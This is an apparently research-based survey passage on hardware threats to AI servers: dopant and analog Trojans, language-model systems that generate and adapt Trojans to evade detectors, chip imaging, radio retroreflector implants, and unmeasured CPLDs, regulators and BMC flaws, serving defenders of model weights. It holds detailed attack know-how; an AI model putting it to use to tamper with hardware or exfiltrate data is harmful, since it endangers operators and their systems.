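A Trojan can change a chip's doping instead of adding gates. Doping means adding impurities to silicon to control how each region conducts. In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* how changing the doping in parts of a few transistors could fix a circuit's output permanently at 0 or 1 without changing the wires or the shapes of the transistors.

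They applied this to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. In its last stage, the generator computes

*r* = AES*ₖ*(*c*)

where *r* is the 128-bit output and the key *k* and the input *c* are 128-bit values that keep changing. The Trojan fixes all of *k* and all but *n* bits of *c*. An attacker who knows the fixed bits has only 2ⁿ possible outputs to try. With *n* = 32, that is about 4.3 billion instead of 2¹²⁸. To everyone else the numbers still look random, because AES scrambles its input so thoroughly, and they passed a standard suite of statistical tests.

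The generator also tests itself at power-up by processing a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum with a stored value. The attacker can simulate this test beforehand and choose fixed bits that give the right checksum, which takes a few billion tries. Intel had left out the usual test ports for security reasons, so the self-test was the only functional test the Trojan had to pass. Becker and colleagues worked with layouts and simulations and did not report a manufactured chip.

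If a Trojan like this weakened the generator that supplies the random number for an ECDSA signature, an attacker might be able to work out the chip's identity key from a single attestation response, using the same arithmetic as in TEE.fail. The same weakness could also expose the temporary secrets behind encrypted sessions, which would let the attacker decrypt recorded traffic.

### A trigger made from a capacitor

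Functional testing finds a Trojan only if the test triggers it, so attackers want a trigger that almost never occurs by accident. Digital circuits that count rare events take up space, so *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) replaces the counter with a capacitor that gains a little charge each time a chosen wire switches.

The circuit charges a small capacitor *C*₁ to the supply voltage *V*, then connects it to a larger one, *C*₂, which is at voltage *V*₀. The voltage on *C*₂ rises by

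Δ*V* = *C*₁(*V* − *V*₀) / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

Charge also leaks away constantly, so the voltage stays near zero unless the wire switches many times in quick succession. Rapid switching pushes the voltage past a threshold, and the Trojan then sets a bit that gives the running program full control of the processor.

Yang and colleagues chose a wire for the trigger that switches when a program divides by zero. Ordinary software rarely does this, but an attacker's program can do it hundreds of times in a row. At the fastest rate tested, the smaller version of the trigger fired after an average of about seven switches. It reset roughly a microsecond after the switching stopped.

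"A2: Analog Malicious Hardware" describes an attack built into a manufactured processor, which makes it better evidence than most work on hardware Trojans. The attack succeeded on all ten chips tested, from −25 to 100 °C, and five ordinary benchmark programs never triggered it. The trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometers on a chip of 2.1 square millimeters. A digital version needed 91 cells. Even under attack, the trigger drew an estimated half a microwatt, while the processor used more than 6 milliwatts on standby, so a power measurement would be unlikely to reveal it.

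The processor was an OR1200, which is far simpler than a server processor. The attacker also has to run a program on the chip, though it needs no special privileges. Running one is easy on a rented cloud server and much harder in a cluster that runs only its owner's code.

### Trojans written by language models

Recent work automates the design of Trojans. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to build a library of triggers and effects, and a small neural network to decide where in a chip to put them. *TrojanGYM* (2026) describes a system in which a language model adapts its Trojans in response to results from detection tools. *CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a language model with a map of how data flow through a design. Every Trojan this system produced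 was syntactically correct, activated under the intended conditions and stayed hidden in large-scale random simulation.

Random simulation is a weak test. If a trigger requires one particular 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion random values per second would need about 585 years on average to hit it. A person could also write a Trojan that passes this test, but automation reduces the skilled labor an attacker needs, including the labor of understanding someone else's design. These tools work on the design before it becomes a layout, so the attacker still needs access at that stage.

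Automation could also help defenders. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) suggests that machine learning could find subtle changes that the researchers' image-matching software missed.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative public test of whether anyone can find a Trojan in a finished chip. The team examined four chips with features from 90 down to 28 nanometers. One member had designed the chips earlier and still had the layouts. Since nobody could alter the finished chips, he made ten changes to each layout instead. His colleagues then looked for the differences between the chips and the layouts without knowing where they were.

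The researchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible, then took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software lined up the pictures with the layout. Where the layout had only filler cells, which have no function, the software looked for vias, the small vertical connections that a working cell needs. It compared every other cell with a reference picture of another cell of the same type.

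| Feature size | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where the pictures were noisier and the cells looked more alike. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. Puschner and colleagues concluded that detection is feasible with good pictures and that the method scales to large chips.

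Dorschel and colleagues tested whether better pictures would be enough. They averaged up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove the noise, then compared the positions of the vias, and found all 40 of the original changes. But Puschner and colleagues had chosen their replacements at random, and a knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look the same. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns on the 28 nm chip, and one such pair on each of the 90 nm and 40 nm chips. In most of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs, like an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged.

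Such swaps are enough for a serious attack. Dorschel and colleagues laid out a small processor called Ibex and swapped two cells at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, so that its check for privileged operations always succeeded. They didn't have the chip made. Their Trojan also has no trigger, so any test in which a program tries something forbidden would expose it, and hiding it better would take many more swaps.

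Becker and colleagues thought inspectors would be practically unable to see doping changes. But *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can distinguish the doping types, though this may take up to 16 times as many pictures as a metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues expect doing this across a whole die to be costly and difficult.

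A designer can avoid the identical pairs by telling the layout software not to use any of the nine cell types involved. On the 28 nm processor, this increased area by only 0.013 percent and power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still put one of the banned cells into the chip, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. Dorschel and colleagues suspect that cells become even harder to tell apart below 28 nm, though they had data from only one 28 nm library. Current AI chips use much finer processes.

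### What imaging cannot settle

The comparison works only if the layout itself contains no Trojan, which Puschner and colleagues assume. If an employee or a supplier of design blocks put the Trojan into the design, the chip matches the layout and the software reports no difference. An AI developer that buys GPUs would normally not have the layout, so it would depend on NVIDIA to do the checking.

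Imaging also destroys the chip, so the operator can't use any chip that has been inspected this way. This matters less if the Trojan is in the masks, the templates the foundry uses to print the chips, because every chip then contains it and an inspector can look for it by destroying just one. But if an attacker has altered one chip in a thousand, an inspector who destroys a hundred has about a 90 percent chance of missing all the altered ones.

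Size is another obstacle. The 28 nm chip was just under one square millimeter and took 36 hours to photograph. The largest AI dies are around 800 square millimeters, so one microscope working at the same speed would take more than three years to photograph one. A well-equipped laboratory could use several faster microscopes, but the finer features on AI dies would also require sharper pictures.

King and colleagues considered running the same work on chips from different makers and comparing the results instead of inspecting the chips. In general, a system needs 3*m* + 1 chips to tolerate *m* malicious ones, so tolerating even one requires four. AI developers are unlikely to buy four times as many GPUs for this.

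### Undocumented functions in shipped chips

Researchers have found hidden functions in commercial chips, although it is usually hard to establish why they are there. In 2012, *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, by Skorobogatov and Woods, reported one in the ProASIC3, a programmable logic chip sold by Actel and later Microsemi. It was an extra function of the debug port, located in the silicon rather than in firmware, that gave access to the chip's configuration.

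An early draft got out in May of that year. According to Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, rumors then spread online that the two researchers had caught Chinese manufacturers putting backdoors into chips. In a reply partly quoted in Schneier's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012), Microsemi referred to an "internal test facility" and said customers could choose a setting that blocks all passcode access to it. The researchers answered that they had extracted the secret key in a day and that it was the same in four of the company's chip families. They also said Microsemi did not tell customers about a special fuse needed to protect the function fully.

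The fact that four product families share a key suggests that it was part of the company's own design rather than the result of tampering at one factory. It doesn't show that anyone meant to spy, since a shared key is also convenient for factory tests. In 2024 the French security company Quarkslab reported that a widely used access-card chip from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics also accepts a secret key common to all cards of that model, and intent is just as hard to prove in that case.

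Intent matters less to the chip's owner than who has the key. Neither attestation nor imaging would reveal functions like these, because they are part of the genuine design. Unlike most Trojans, though, they tend to have an access point that outsiders can look for, such as a debug port or a radio interface.

### Whether a state would bother

A state that wants model weights has cheaper options than a hardware Trojan. An implant can cost a few dollars and a memory interposer less than $1,000, while exploiting firmware flaws requires no hardware. A Trojan requires access to a design team, a supplier or a foundry, and the attacker must act long before the chips reach a data center. If the Trojan fails, the attacker has to wait for the next version of the chip. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. Few people look for them, so this is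 weak evidence that none existed, but it fits the view that states usually have easier methods.

King and colleagues expected governments to pay the price anyway if the attacks were valuable enough. The main attraction is that a single change to a chip's design reaches every unit sold, so the attacker doesn't have to intercept shipments or add a part to the board. An implant has to go into each server separately, and each installation risks discovery. Replacing a suspect card with a new one of the same model installs another copy of the altered chip.

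Wide distribution also has drawbacks for the attacker. The Trojan reaches customers the attacker has no interest in, possibly including the attacker's own government, and any laboratory can buy a sample to examine. The attacker still has to get a trigger to the chip and the stolen data out. A network card is better placed for both than a GPU, which normally communicates through the rest of the server.

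A Trojan is therefore probably a poor first choice for most states. It is more attractive to a state that already has an agent at a chip designer or controls a company that licenses circuit blocks, because that state can get the same reach with much less effort. The Trojan is also in the layout files, so a laboratory that compares the chip with those files will find that they match.

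## Passive radio devices that carry no electronic identity

A spying implant has to get its data out of the building. Sending it over the network can leave traces in logs, and a radio transmitter needs power and gives off a signal that a search team can find. A retroreflector uses neither the network nor a transmitter. It is a small circuit on a wire that changes how the wire reflects radio waves, and it reveals data only while an attacker aims a radio beam at it from outside.

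The simplest retroreflector consists of one transistor and an antenna. It has no processor, firmware or key and puts no messages on any bus, so a verifier has nothing to challenge. The chips at both ends of the wire it taps are genuine and pass attestation. Like a passive interposer, a retroreflector can only read data, so it cannot alter firmware or type commands.

### How a reflection carries data

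A piece of metal of suitable length acts as an antenna and reflects some of the radio energy that reaches it. The amount depends on what connects the antenna's two halves. Granier, Davy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecthernet*, give the reflection coefficient as

Γ = (*Z*ₗ − *Z*ₐ*) / (*Z*ₗ + *Z*ₐ)

where *Z*ₐ is the antenna's impedance (its opposition to alternating current), *Z*ₗ is the impedance of the part connecting the halves, and the asterisk marks a complex conjugate. If the two impedances match, Γ is 0 and the antenna reflects nothing. If the connection is an open gap, Γ is 1 and it reflects everything. Real implants stay somewhere between these extremes.

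In the usual design, the attacker turns a cable's metal shielding into the two halves of an antenna and joins them with a transistor. The data wire runs to the transistor's gate, its control input. A 1 on the wire turns the transistor on, which connects the halves, and a 0 leaves it off. The antenna's reflection therefore changes with the data, and a receiver can recover the bits from it. RFID tags in shops and entry badges work on the same principle.

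The echo is weak, because the beam spreads out on its way to the implant and the reflection spreads out again on its way back. In open air the received power is

*P*ᵣ = *P*ₜ*G*²*λ*²*σ* / ((4π)³*R*⁴)

where *P*ₜ is the transmitted power, *G* the gain of the antennas, *λ* the wavelength, *σ* a measure of how strongly the implant reflects, and *R* the distance. Doubling the distance takes sixteen times the power. More power also means stronger reflections from walls and furniture, and at some point these overwhelm the receiver and hide the implant's echo.

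### From a wooden plaque to the NSA catalog

In August 1945, a group of Soviet children gave the US ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the study of the ambassador's residence for about seven years. The carving contained a small metal cavity with a thin membrane, attached to an antenna. Voices in the room made the membrane vibrate, which changed how the antenna reflected a Soviet radio beam. The device had no battery or electronic components.

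Motherboard's *Let's Play NSA! The Hackers Open-Sourcing Top Secret Spy Tools* recounts how a British radio technician came across the conversations on one frequency while listening to Russian air traffic. Searchers found the device in 1952. Anyone who tuned in could receive the reflected signal, which is still a weakness of the method.

Retroreflectors then largely disappeared from public view until December 2013, when *Der Spiegel* published a leaked catalog of NSA spying equipment. NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008) lists four of them, at $30 each:

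- RAGEMASTER sat in a monitor cable and tapped the red line of the analog video signal, which gave the most readable picture.
- SURLYSPAWN tapped a keyboard's data line. It generated a steady oscillation and shifted its frequency with the data.
- LOUDAUTO picked up speech at normal office volume from more than 6 meters away.
- TAWDRYYARD was a beacon that a radar unit could find within about 15 meters. Its main use was to locate RAGEMASTER units. A coin battery could run it for months or years.

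Some of these devices used a little power, but none of them transmitted. The catalog describes RAGEMASTER as operational and the processing of signals from the other three as still in development. The catalog is therefore good evidence that the agency could read a monitor this way, but weaker evidence that the other three devices worked. None of the four was designed for a server's internal buses.

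The catalog also describes the radar units that supplied the beam. The CTX4000 had a bandwidth of up to 45 megahertz and put out up to 2 watts by itself, or up to 1 kilowatt with external amplifiers. Its planned successor, PHOTOANGLO, would have a bandwidth of 450 megahertz and fit in a slim briefcase.

### What researchers have reproduced

The engineer Michael Ossmann read the catalog and set out to show how easy such devices are to build. According to Motherboard, his first working test used a toy radar gun that costs about $30, a transistor and a short piece of wire. He later built implants for PS/2 and USB keyboards and for VGA monitors for a hobbyist project called the NSA Playset. Schneier's *Building Retro Reflectors* quotes a description of the bugs as little more than a tiny transistor and a 2-centimeter wire. According to the abstract of Ossmann's August 2014 DEF CON talk, *The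 NSA Playset*, the talk was the first public demonstration of the technology. His work showed that the principle works with cheap parts, but not how far away the attacker can be or how fast the signal can run.

Wakabayashi, Maruyama and colleagues (2018), in *A Feasibility Study of Radio-frequency Retroreflector Attack*, measured the attack's range and data rate with about $5,000 of equipment. They built a transistor into a meter of coaxial cable and fed it test patterns, then repeated the attack on a USB keyboard cable. Their summary gives the limits as roughly 10 meters and 10 megabits per second, but these come from separate tests. They read a 2-megabit-per-second signal from 10 meters away and a 10-megabit-per-second signal from 1 meter away.

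The keyboard was much harder to read than the test pattern. The team recovered all but one of 97 characters at 1.5 meters, but none at 2 meters. The fourth-power law explains part of this drop, since the extra half meter reduces the received power by about two thirds. The team also found it very difficult to get the frequency and the antenna positions right, and expected better decoding software to extend the range.

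Granier and colleagues moved on to 100-megabit Ethernet, which sends 125 million symbols per second using three voltage levels. A single transistor can't distinguish all three. But the data are encoded only in whether the level changes from one symbol to the next, and the signal never goes directly from one outer level to the other. An implant therefore only has to distinguish the middle level, where the two wires of a pair have the same voltage, from the outer ones. Two diodes and two resistors do this, and they are small enough to fit inside the cable.

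| Test | Signal rate | Distance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wakabayashi and colleagues, test pattern | 2 Mbit/s | 10 m | 2 of 31 bits wrong, nothing readable at 11 m |
| Same, faster pattern | 10 Mbit/s | 1 m | Readable, but 20 Mbit/s failed |
| Same, USB keyboard | 1.5 Mbit/s | 1.5 m | 1 of 97 characters wrong |
| Granier and colleagues, Ethernet in an echo-free chamber | 125 million symbols/s | 4 m | About 1 bit in 100 wrong in a sample packet |
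| Same, in an office | 125 million symbols/s | 3 m | Fewer than 1 bit in 10 wrong |

The Ethernet result is a large increase in speed, but the test conditions were favorable. The cable linked a laptop to a hobbyist computer in plain view of the antennas, and the receiver's memory filled after about 2 milliseconds. The packets carried a repeated pattern that the team had chosen. The implant covered only one direction of traffic, though Granier and colleagues say a second implant could cover the other. ACLU's *NSA's Spy Catalogue* (2013) dates the NSA's document to 2008, so the agency was planning a radar unit with enough bandwidth for this attack eighteen years before anyone published it.

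The beam in the office had a power of only 20 milliwatts. By the formula above, the CTX4000's 1 kilowatt would extend the range from 3 meters to about 45 meters in open air, if the receiver could handle the stronger background.

### What encryption hides

If the wire carries encrypted data, the echo contains only ciphertext, although Granier and colleagues note that any unencrypted outer layers of a packet help to identify the machines involved. Ethernet also scrambles data to reduce interference, but the team undid this by watching the link while it was idle, when the original data are all 1s.

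Encryption does not protect against taps on analog video, hidden microphones or beacons, whether or not they work by reflecting radio signals. Many servers still have an analog VGA socket where a technician can plug in a screen. The fans in a GPU hall would probably drown out most conversation, so a microphone would be more useful in a meeting room. An attacker could use a beacon to find the rack that holds a particular server, which matters mainly if that server contains another implant.

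Ordinary USB keyboards and serial consoles send digital data unencrypted. Cryptography could protect both in principle, but operators can't turn it on because the equipment doesn't support it.

### Retroreflectors in a GPU hall

None of these experiments took place in a server hall, so their relevance to AI clusters has to be inferred. Speed alone makes an attack look impractical on the links that carry model weights inside a server. One lane of PCI Express 5.0 carries 32 billion symbols per second, 256 times as many as the Ethernet link that Granier and colleagues read, and the echo would occupy tens of gigahertz of radio spectrum. A GPU typically uses sixteen lanes in each direction, and the attacker would need an implant on every one. In *Radio-Frequency Retroreflector Attacks*, Granier and Sarrazin (2026) read three implants at once, one for each color of a VGA signal, using the small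 phase differences between implants in different places.

Fast wires also tolerate little interference. Even on the slow USB cable, the keyboard stopped working until Wakabayashi and colleagues put a resistor in front of the transistor. Granier and colleagues warn that their implant might break the connection on a very long Ethernet cable. Much of the traffic between racks travels over optical fiber, which carries no electrical signal to tap.

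Radio works poorly in the data hall because metal cases and racks block or scatter the beam, thousands of power supplies and processors add noise, and spinning fans change the background reflections. Shaping the beam may reduce the problem of scattering, though. Granier and Sarrazin did this with 152 programmable elements and gained about 15 decibels, a factor of roughly 30 in power, when focusing on a transmitter behind half a meter of scattering material. If that gain carried over to a retroreflector, it would slightly more than double the range under the fourth-power law.

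The attacker also needs a transmitter and receiver nearby. Granier and colleagues point out that nobody has to touch the implant again after it is installed. In a guarded building, however, getting within 3 meters of it is nearly as hard as touching it. A briefcase radar might work in a data center shared by several companies, where a tenant has a reason to be in the next aisle. In a developer's own data center, the attacker would need an insider or a radar unit hidden in other equipment.

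Slow connections that carry short secrets are better targets. Serial consoles commonly run at about 0.1 megabits per second, well within the rates that Wakabayashi and colleagues achieved. The bus between a TPM and a processor is faster, often tens of megabits per second, but still slower than the Ethernet link. If the bus carries a disk encryption key unencrypted, the attacker needs to catch only one brief message. But an implant inside a server's metal case would have trouble getting a signal out, and the case has no room for the antennas of 30 centimeters to a meter that the two teams used.

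Cables outside the case avoid this problem, and the one that leads to the BMC's network port may be the most exposed. It is usually copper, and a plain copper cable has no chip that could identify it. Many of these ports run at a gigabit per second, but the implant can use the cable's spare wires as its antenna, which forces the link down to 100 megabits per second. Software at either end could report the drop. Granier and colleagues note that operators sometimes leave traffic on isolated internal networks unencrypted because they consider the wiring safe. Passwords and keys are sent over a management network, but there is no reason to send model weights over one. A terabyte of weights would take about a day to cross at 100 megabits per second.

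Errors matter more for a key than for typed text. If 1 bit in 100 is wrong, a 256-bit key contains two or three errors on average. An attacker who can test guesses could try every combination of up to three wrong bits, about 2.8 million, and would succeed about three times in four if the errors were independent. If 1 bit in 10 is wrong, the key contains about 26 errors on average, and there are far too many combinations to try. The attacker would then have to record the same key several times, for example each time the server starts, and average the results.

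### Shielding and its gaps

A metal enclosure weakens both the attacker's beam on its way in and the echo on its way out. If the enclosure reduces radio power by *S* decibels in each direction, the attacker's range shrinks by a factor of 10^(*S*/20). A 30-decibel shield, which lets through a thousandth of the power each way, would cut a range of 3 meters to about 10 centimeters. The attacker would need a million times as much power to restore the original range.

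The shielding inside a cable doesn't provide this protection, because the implant uses it as the antenna. The metal has to enclose the whole cable, and therefore the rack or the room. A GPU hall is harder to shield than an office because the shield needs large openings for air or cooling water, and heavy power lines have to pass through it. Each metal conductor that crosses the shield needs a filter to stop radio signals from traveling along it. *Hacking the “unhackable” chips* (it4sec) summarizes an attack by Taiki Kitazawa and colleagues on shielded devices, in which the attacker sends in radio waves and observes the reflections through the power cable of the device's adapter.

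That attack works on the protected chip itself and needs no implant on its wires. Ossmann suspected in 2014 that unmodified electronics might be vulnerable to a radio beam. *Echo TEMPEST* (Kaji, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2023) studies leaks that such a beam induces in devices whose own emissions are too weak to be worth recording. If methods like these become practical at a distance, inspecting the hardware would not help, because the attacker would have added nothing to it, but shielding would still work.

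Shielding fails if the radar unit is inside the enclosure, so the operator also has to control what comes in and listen for unexpected transmissions. An idle retroreflector is silent, and according to Wakabayashi and colleagues, one that a manufacturer has built into a cable is very hard to find because the owner has no earlier measurement to compare the cable with. *Electromagnetic Information Extortion from Electronic Devices Using Interceptor and Its Countermeasure* (Kinugawa, Fujimoto and Hayashi, 2019) proposes both passive monitoring and active probing for changes in the device and the radio environment around it. A defender who probes has some advantages over the attacker, such as standing next to the cable and sending a known pattern through it while looking for that pattern in the echo.

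Encrypting the management network costs much less than building a shielded hall. Replacing copper with optical fiber would remove the wire that the implant needs, at least outside the server's case.

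## What AI servers in use leave unmeasured

A retroreflector has no identity, because someone added it in secret. Many parts that a server's maker installed also lack one. Some run firmware that an attacker could replace, and others accept commands from any chip on the same bus, so an attacker may be able to misuse them without adding hardware.

### The programmable parts of a DGX B300

NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 kinds of firmware in the DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs. This list can be compared with what NVIDIA has published about attestation.

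The list includes four complex programmable logic devices (CPLDs), chips whose circuits depend on a stored configuration. A CPLD typically switches on a board's power supplies in the right order and releases the other chips from reset. The server also contains retimers, which receive a high-speed signal partway across the board, clean it and send it on.

| Part | On the firmware list? | Identity | Measurements |
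| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs | Yes | Own key | Firmware and driver |
| Main processors | Yes | Own key | Startup firmware, through a separate root-of-trust chip and the TPM |
| BMC | Yes | Key in a separate root-of-trust chip | Contents of its flash |
| Management controller, FPGA and NVLink switches on the GPU tray | Yes | Presumably a key in a root-of-trust chip | Presumably the contents of their flash |
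| ConnectX-8 network cards | Yes | Own key | Firmware and configuration |
| BlueField-3 network card | Yes | Own key, and a root-of-trust chip for the card's own BMC | Firmware of both |
| TPM | Yes | Own key | Stores those of other parts |
| Storage drives | Yes | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Intel 1-gigabit network card | Yes | None documented | None documented |
| PCI Express switches | Yes | None documented | None documented |
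| CPLDs | Yes | None documented | None documented |
| Power supplies | Yes | None documented | None documented |
| PCI Express retimers | No | None documented | None documented |
| Voltage regulators | No | None documented | None documented |
| Fan controllers | No | None documented | None documented |
| Optical modules | No | None documented | None documented |

Attestation covers the computing chips well. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, it shows whether a GPU's measurements match the reference values for its firmware and driver. NVIDIA lists two separate attestation targets for the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor and BMC.

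The lower rows are less certain, because a manufacturer may have built in an identity that NVIDIA doesn't describe or use. The firmware list also omits some parts, including retimers and optical modules. NVIDIA's fix notes show that the server contains both, because they mention a startup fault between network cards and a retimer, and a signal problem between a ConnectX-8 and an optical module. NVIDIA (2025) lists retimers with their own firmware on both trays of the older DGX B200, so the B300's retimers presumably have firmware too.

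The evidence is firmer for NVIDIA's GB200 rack. NVIDIA names every part of the rack's switch tray that attests, including an FPGA (a larger programmable logic chip). NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Previous Releases* lists four CPLDs with updatable firmware in the same tray, and none of them is among the parts that attest. NVIDIA revises this firmware regularly, and one of the four went from revision 0800 to revision 1700 between the first release and version 1.3.6. The rack's power supplies and the controllers that manage them also have updatable firmware.

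Even the parts that do attest are only partly covered. The TPM on the switch tray covers the programs that load the operating system but only some of the startup settings. NVIDIA also tells verifiers to ignore any measurement for which it supplies no reference value.

### Voltage regulators that obey the wrong chip

In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) tested what an attacker can do with the voltage regulators on the Supermicro X11SSL, a common server board. The regulators take commands over the Power Management Bus (PMBus), which by default is connected to the BMC and to another management bus that the main processor can use. Weaknesses in the BMC's update process and management interface let Chen and Oswald send commands to the regulators. An attacker needed administrator rights on the server's operating system, but no BMC password or physical access.

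Chen and Oswald then lowered the processor's supply voltage until calculations inside an SGX enclave produced wrong results. Intel had blocked earlier attacks of this kind by disabling the processor's own voltage controls, but the voltage regulator still accepted the same change from outside the processor. They also showed that raising the voltage beyond its specified range could permanently damage a Xeon processor.

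Measuring the regulator's firmware would not have revealed the attack, because unaltered firmware will follow a valid command. If the attacker reached the bus by replacing the BMC's firmware, a separate root-of-trust chip could detect the replacement, but it would not detect an attacker who exploited a flaw in genuine firmware.

The experiments used ordinary server boards, so they don't show that a DGX B300 has the same weakness. An attack on an AI server could be hard to recognize, though. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guide for NIST, describes silent data corruption, in which a defective processor or GPU returns a wrong result without reporting an error. A voltage that is slightly too low could have the same effect. An operator who found the errors would probably blame the chip and replace it, leaving the attacker in control of the regulator.

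### A trust anchor with an editable configuration

Programmable logic is a more serious gap, because other security checks can depend on it. In 2019 Red Balloon Security disclosed Thrangrycat, an attack on Cisco's Trust Anchor module, the root of trust in many of Cisco's routers, switches and firewalls. The module checks the first code that runs at startup and resets the processor if the check fails.

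Cisco built the module from an FPGA that loaded its configuration from an unprotected flash chip. An attacker with full control of the router's operating system could rewrite that configuration so that the module no longer reset the processor, and the router would start altered software as if it had passed the module's check. The attacker could also block later updates to the module. Red Balloon demonstrated the attack on a Cisco ASR 1001-X router and carried it out remotely by combining it with a flaw in the router's web interface.

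NVIDIA's design avoids this mistake, since each of its root-of-trust chips measures its own firmware as well as the firmware it protects. But the CPLDs on the GB200 switch tray have no such check. The Trusted Computing Group warns that on some systems a CPLD already sits between the processor and the TPM, where altered logic could act as an interposer. A CPLD that controls reset lines might also be able to carry out the reset attack on the TPM.

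NVIDIA's firmware list doesn't show whether any of the four CPLDs in the DGX B300 is in such a position. One is a plausible candidate because it is on the server's DC-SCM, a plug-in management module that holds the BMC and often the TPM in the industry's standard design.

An attacker would still need to change the CPLD's configuration. On the DGX B200, administrators can update firmware through the BMC or the server's operating system, so an attacker could start by taking control of either. NVIDIA encrypts the server's firmware and checks its signatures, which should prevent an attacker from installing arbitrary code wherever the check applies. However, an old, genuine version with a known flaw would still have a valid signature, and NVIDIA's update guide includes a procedure for forcing a downgrade. New CPLD firmware takes effect only when someone cuts all power to the server, so an attacker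 might have to wait months or cause a fault that leads a technician to disconnect the power.

### Parts on the data path

PCI Express switches read the address on each packet and forward the packet to a GPU, network card or drive. An attacker who replaced a switch's firmware might be able to copy packets or redirect them. The switch would then act as an interposer, but an inspector would expect to find it there because NVIDIA installed it.

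A retimer also handles every bit that crosses its link, but it does so in fixed circuits, so its firmware may have no access to the data. Malicious firmware could more easily make the link unreliable. Optical modules carry the traffic between racks, and it is also uncertain whether their firmware can access the data.

Encryption limits what all these parts can read. When the operator turns on NVIDIA's protected mode, a PCI Express switch carries only ciphertext between processor and GPU. If the mode is off, model weights may pass through the switch unencrypted. Encrypting traffic between servers gives similar protection against optical modules and the cables that connect them.

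An operator can encrypt weights before storing them so that nobody can read them off the drive, but a drive with altered firmware can still return an old copy. It could also return a genuine file when the processor checks it and a different one on the next read, much as Bosch and Hudson's second flash chip did. As with that chip, the defense is for the processor to use only the copy it checked.

Power supplies and fans carry no model data, so sabotage is the main concern. A fan that slows down can force the GPUs to run slower or shut off. A power supply can switch off, though servers have spares. The DGX B200 has six power supplies in total, according to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1*. Identical malicious firmware in all six would defeat that redundancy.

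### Measurements that the attacker controls

An operator who knows that nothing measures the CPLDs can at least treat them as untrusted. A false measurement does more harm than a missing one, because it gives the operator a reason to trust a compromised part.

The firmware inventory on the NVIDIA switch tray's BMC includes a CPLD, but that entry is only the BMC's own report. An attacker who controls the BMC could presumably report any version, even if the CPLD ran something else. Signed measurements from a root-of-trust chip, which the BMC only forwards, are much better evidence.

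The BMC also gives the verifier the list of parts available for attestation. A compromised BMC could omit a part that would fail, and a verifier relying on this list would check the remaining parts and report success. In the server attestation design from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware, the platform first determines which devices are present. Operators can avoid depending on the BMC for this step by comparing its list with their own record of each model's parts.

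The Trusted Computing Group assumes that someone with physical access can bypass a separate root-of-trust chip that protects startup firmware. Hudson's resistor replacement is one way to do this.

### Attacks on BMCs in use

Attackers have exploited CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that let them bypass the login on MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. The security company Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025, with the maximum severity score of 10. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, the first BMC flaw listed there. The affected machines included HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight GPUs.

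The catalog entry is strong evidence that someone used the flaw, but it doesn't identify the attackers or the servers they broke into. Because the flaw was in genuine firmware, the vulnerable BMC would have passed a check against the reference values for its version. Once the maker fixes such a flaw, though, the operator can use attestation to find every server still running the old version by rejecting that version's hash.

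The Supermicro bypasses that Ivanov recounts exploited the way the BMC validated its firmware. The BMC hashed the regions listed in a table inside each firmware image and compared the result with the signed value. In 2025, researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, found that an attacker could place a false table in an unsigned part of the image. The BMC would then hash genuine data that the attacker had moved elsewhere and accept the image, but run different code. The attacker needed administrator access to the BMC.

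Binarly reported two flaws that let an attacker choose which data the BMC's cryptographic checks covered, though the cryptography itself was sound. One defeated Supermicro's fix for an earlier vulnerability. The other also bypassed the BMC's root of trust, which should have caught the altered firmware at startup. An independent chip that hashes the whole flash, using its own list of regions, would avoid this error.

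Access to a BMC is therefore a realistic route to the unmeasured parts. An attacker could exploit a BMC flaw over the management network, install malicious firmware in a part that nothing measures, and then restore the BMC to its original state. Every later attestation of the BMC would be correct. There is no public case of anyone doing all of this on an AI server, and the signature checks on each part might stop it.

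### Extending attestation to more parts

Server makers are adding SPDM to plug-in cards first. HPE has used it to authenticate cards since version 1.10 of iLO 6, its management controller. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM support in the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, the BlueField-3 and the NVLink 6 switch chip.

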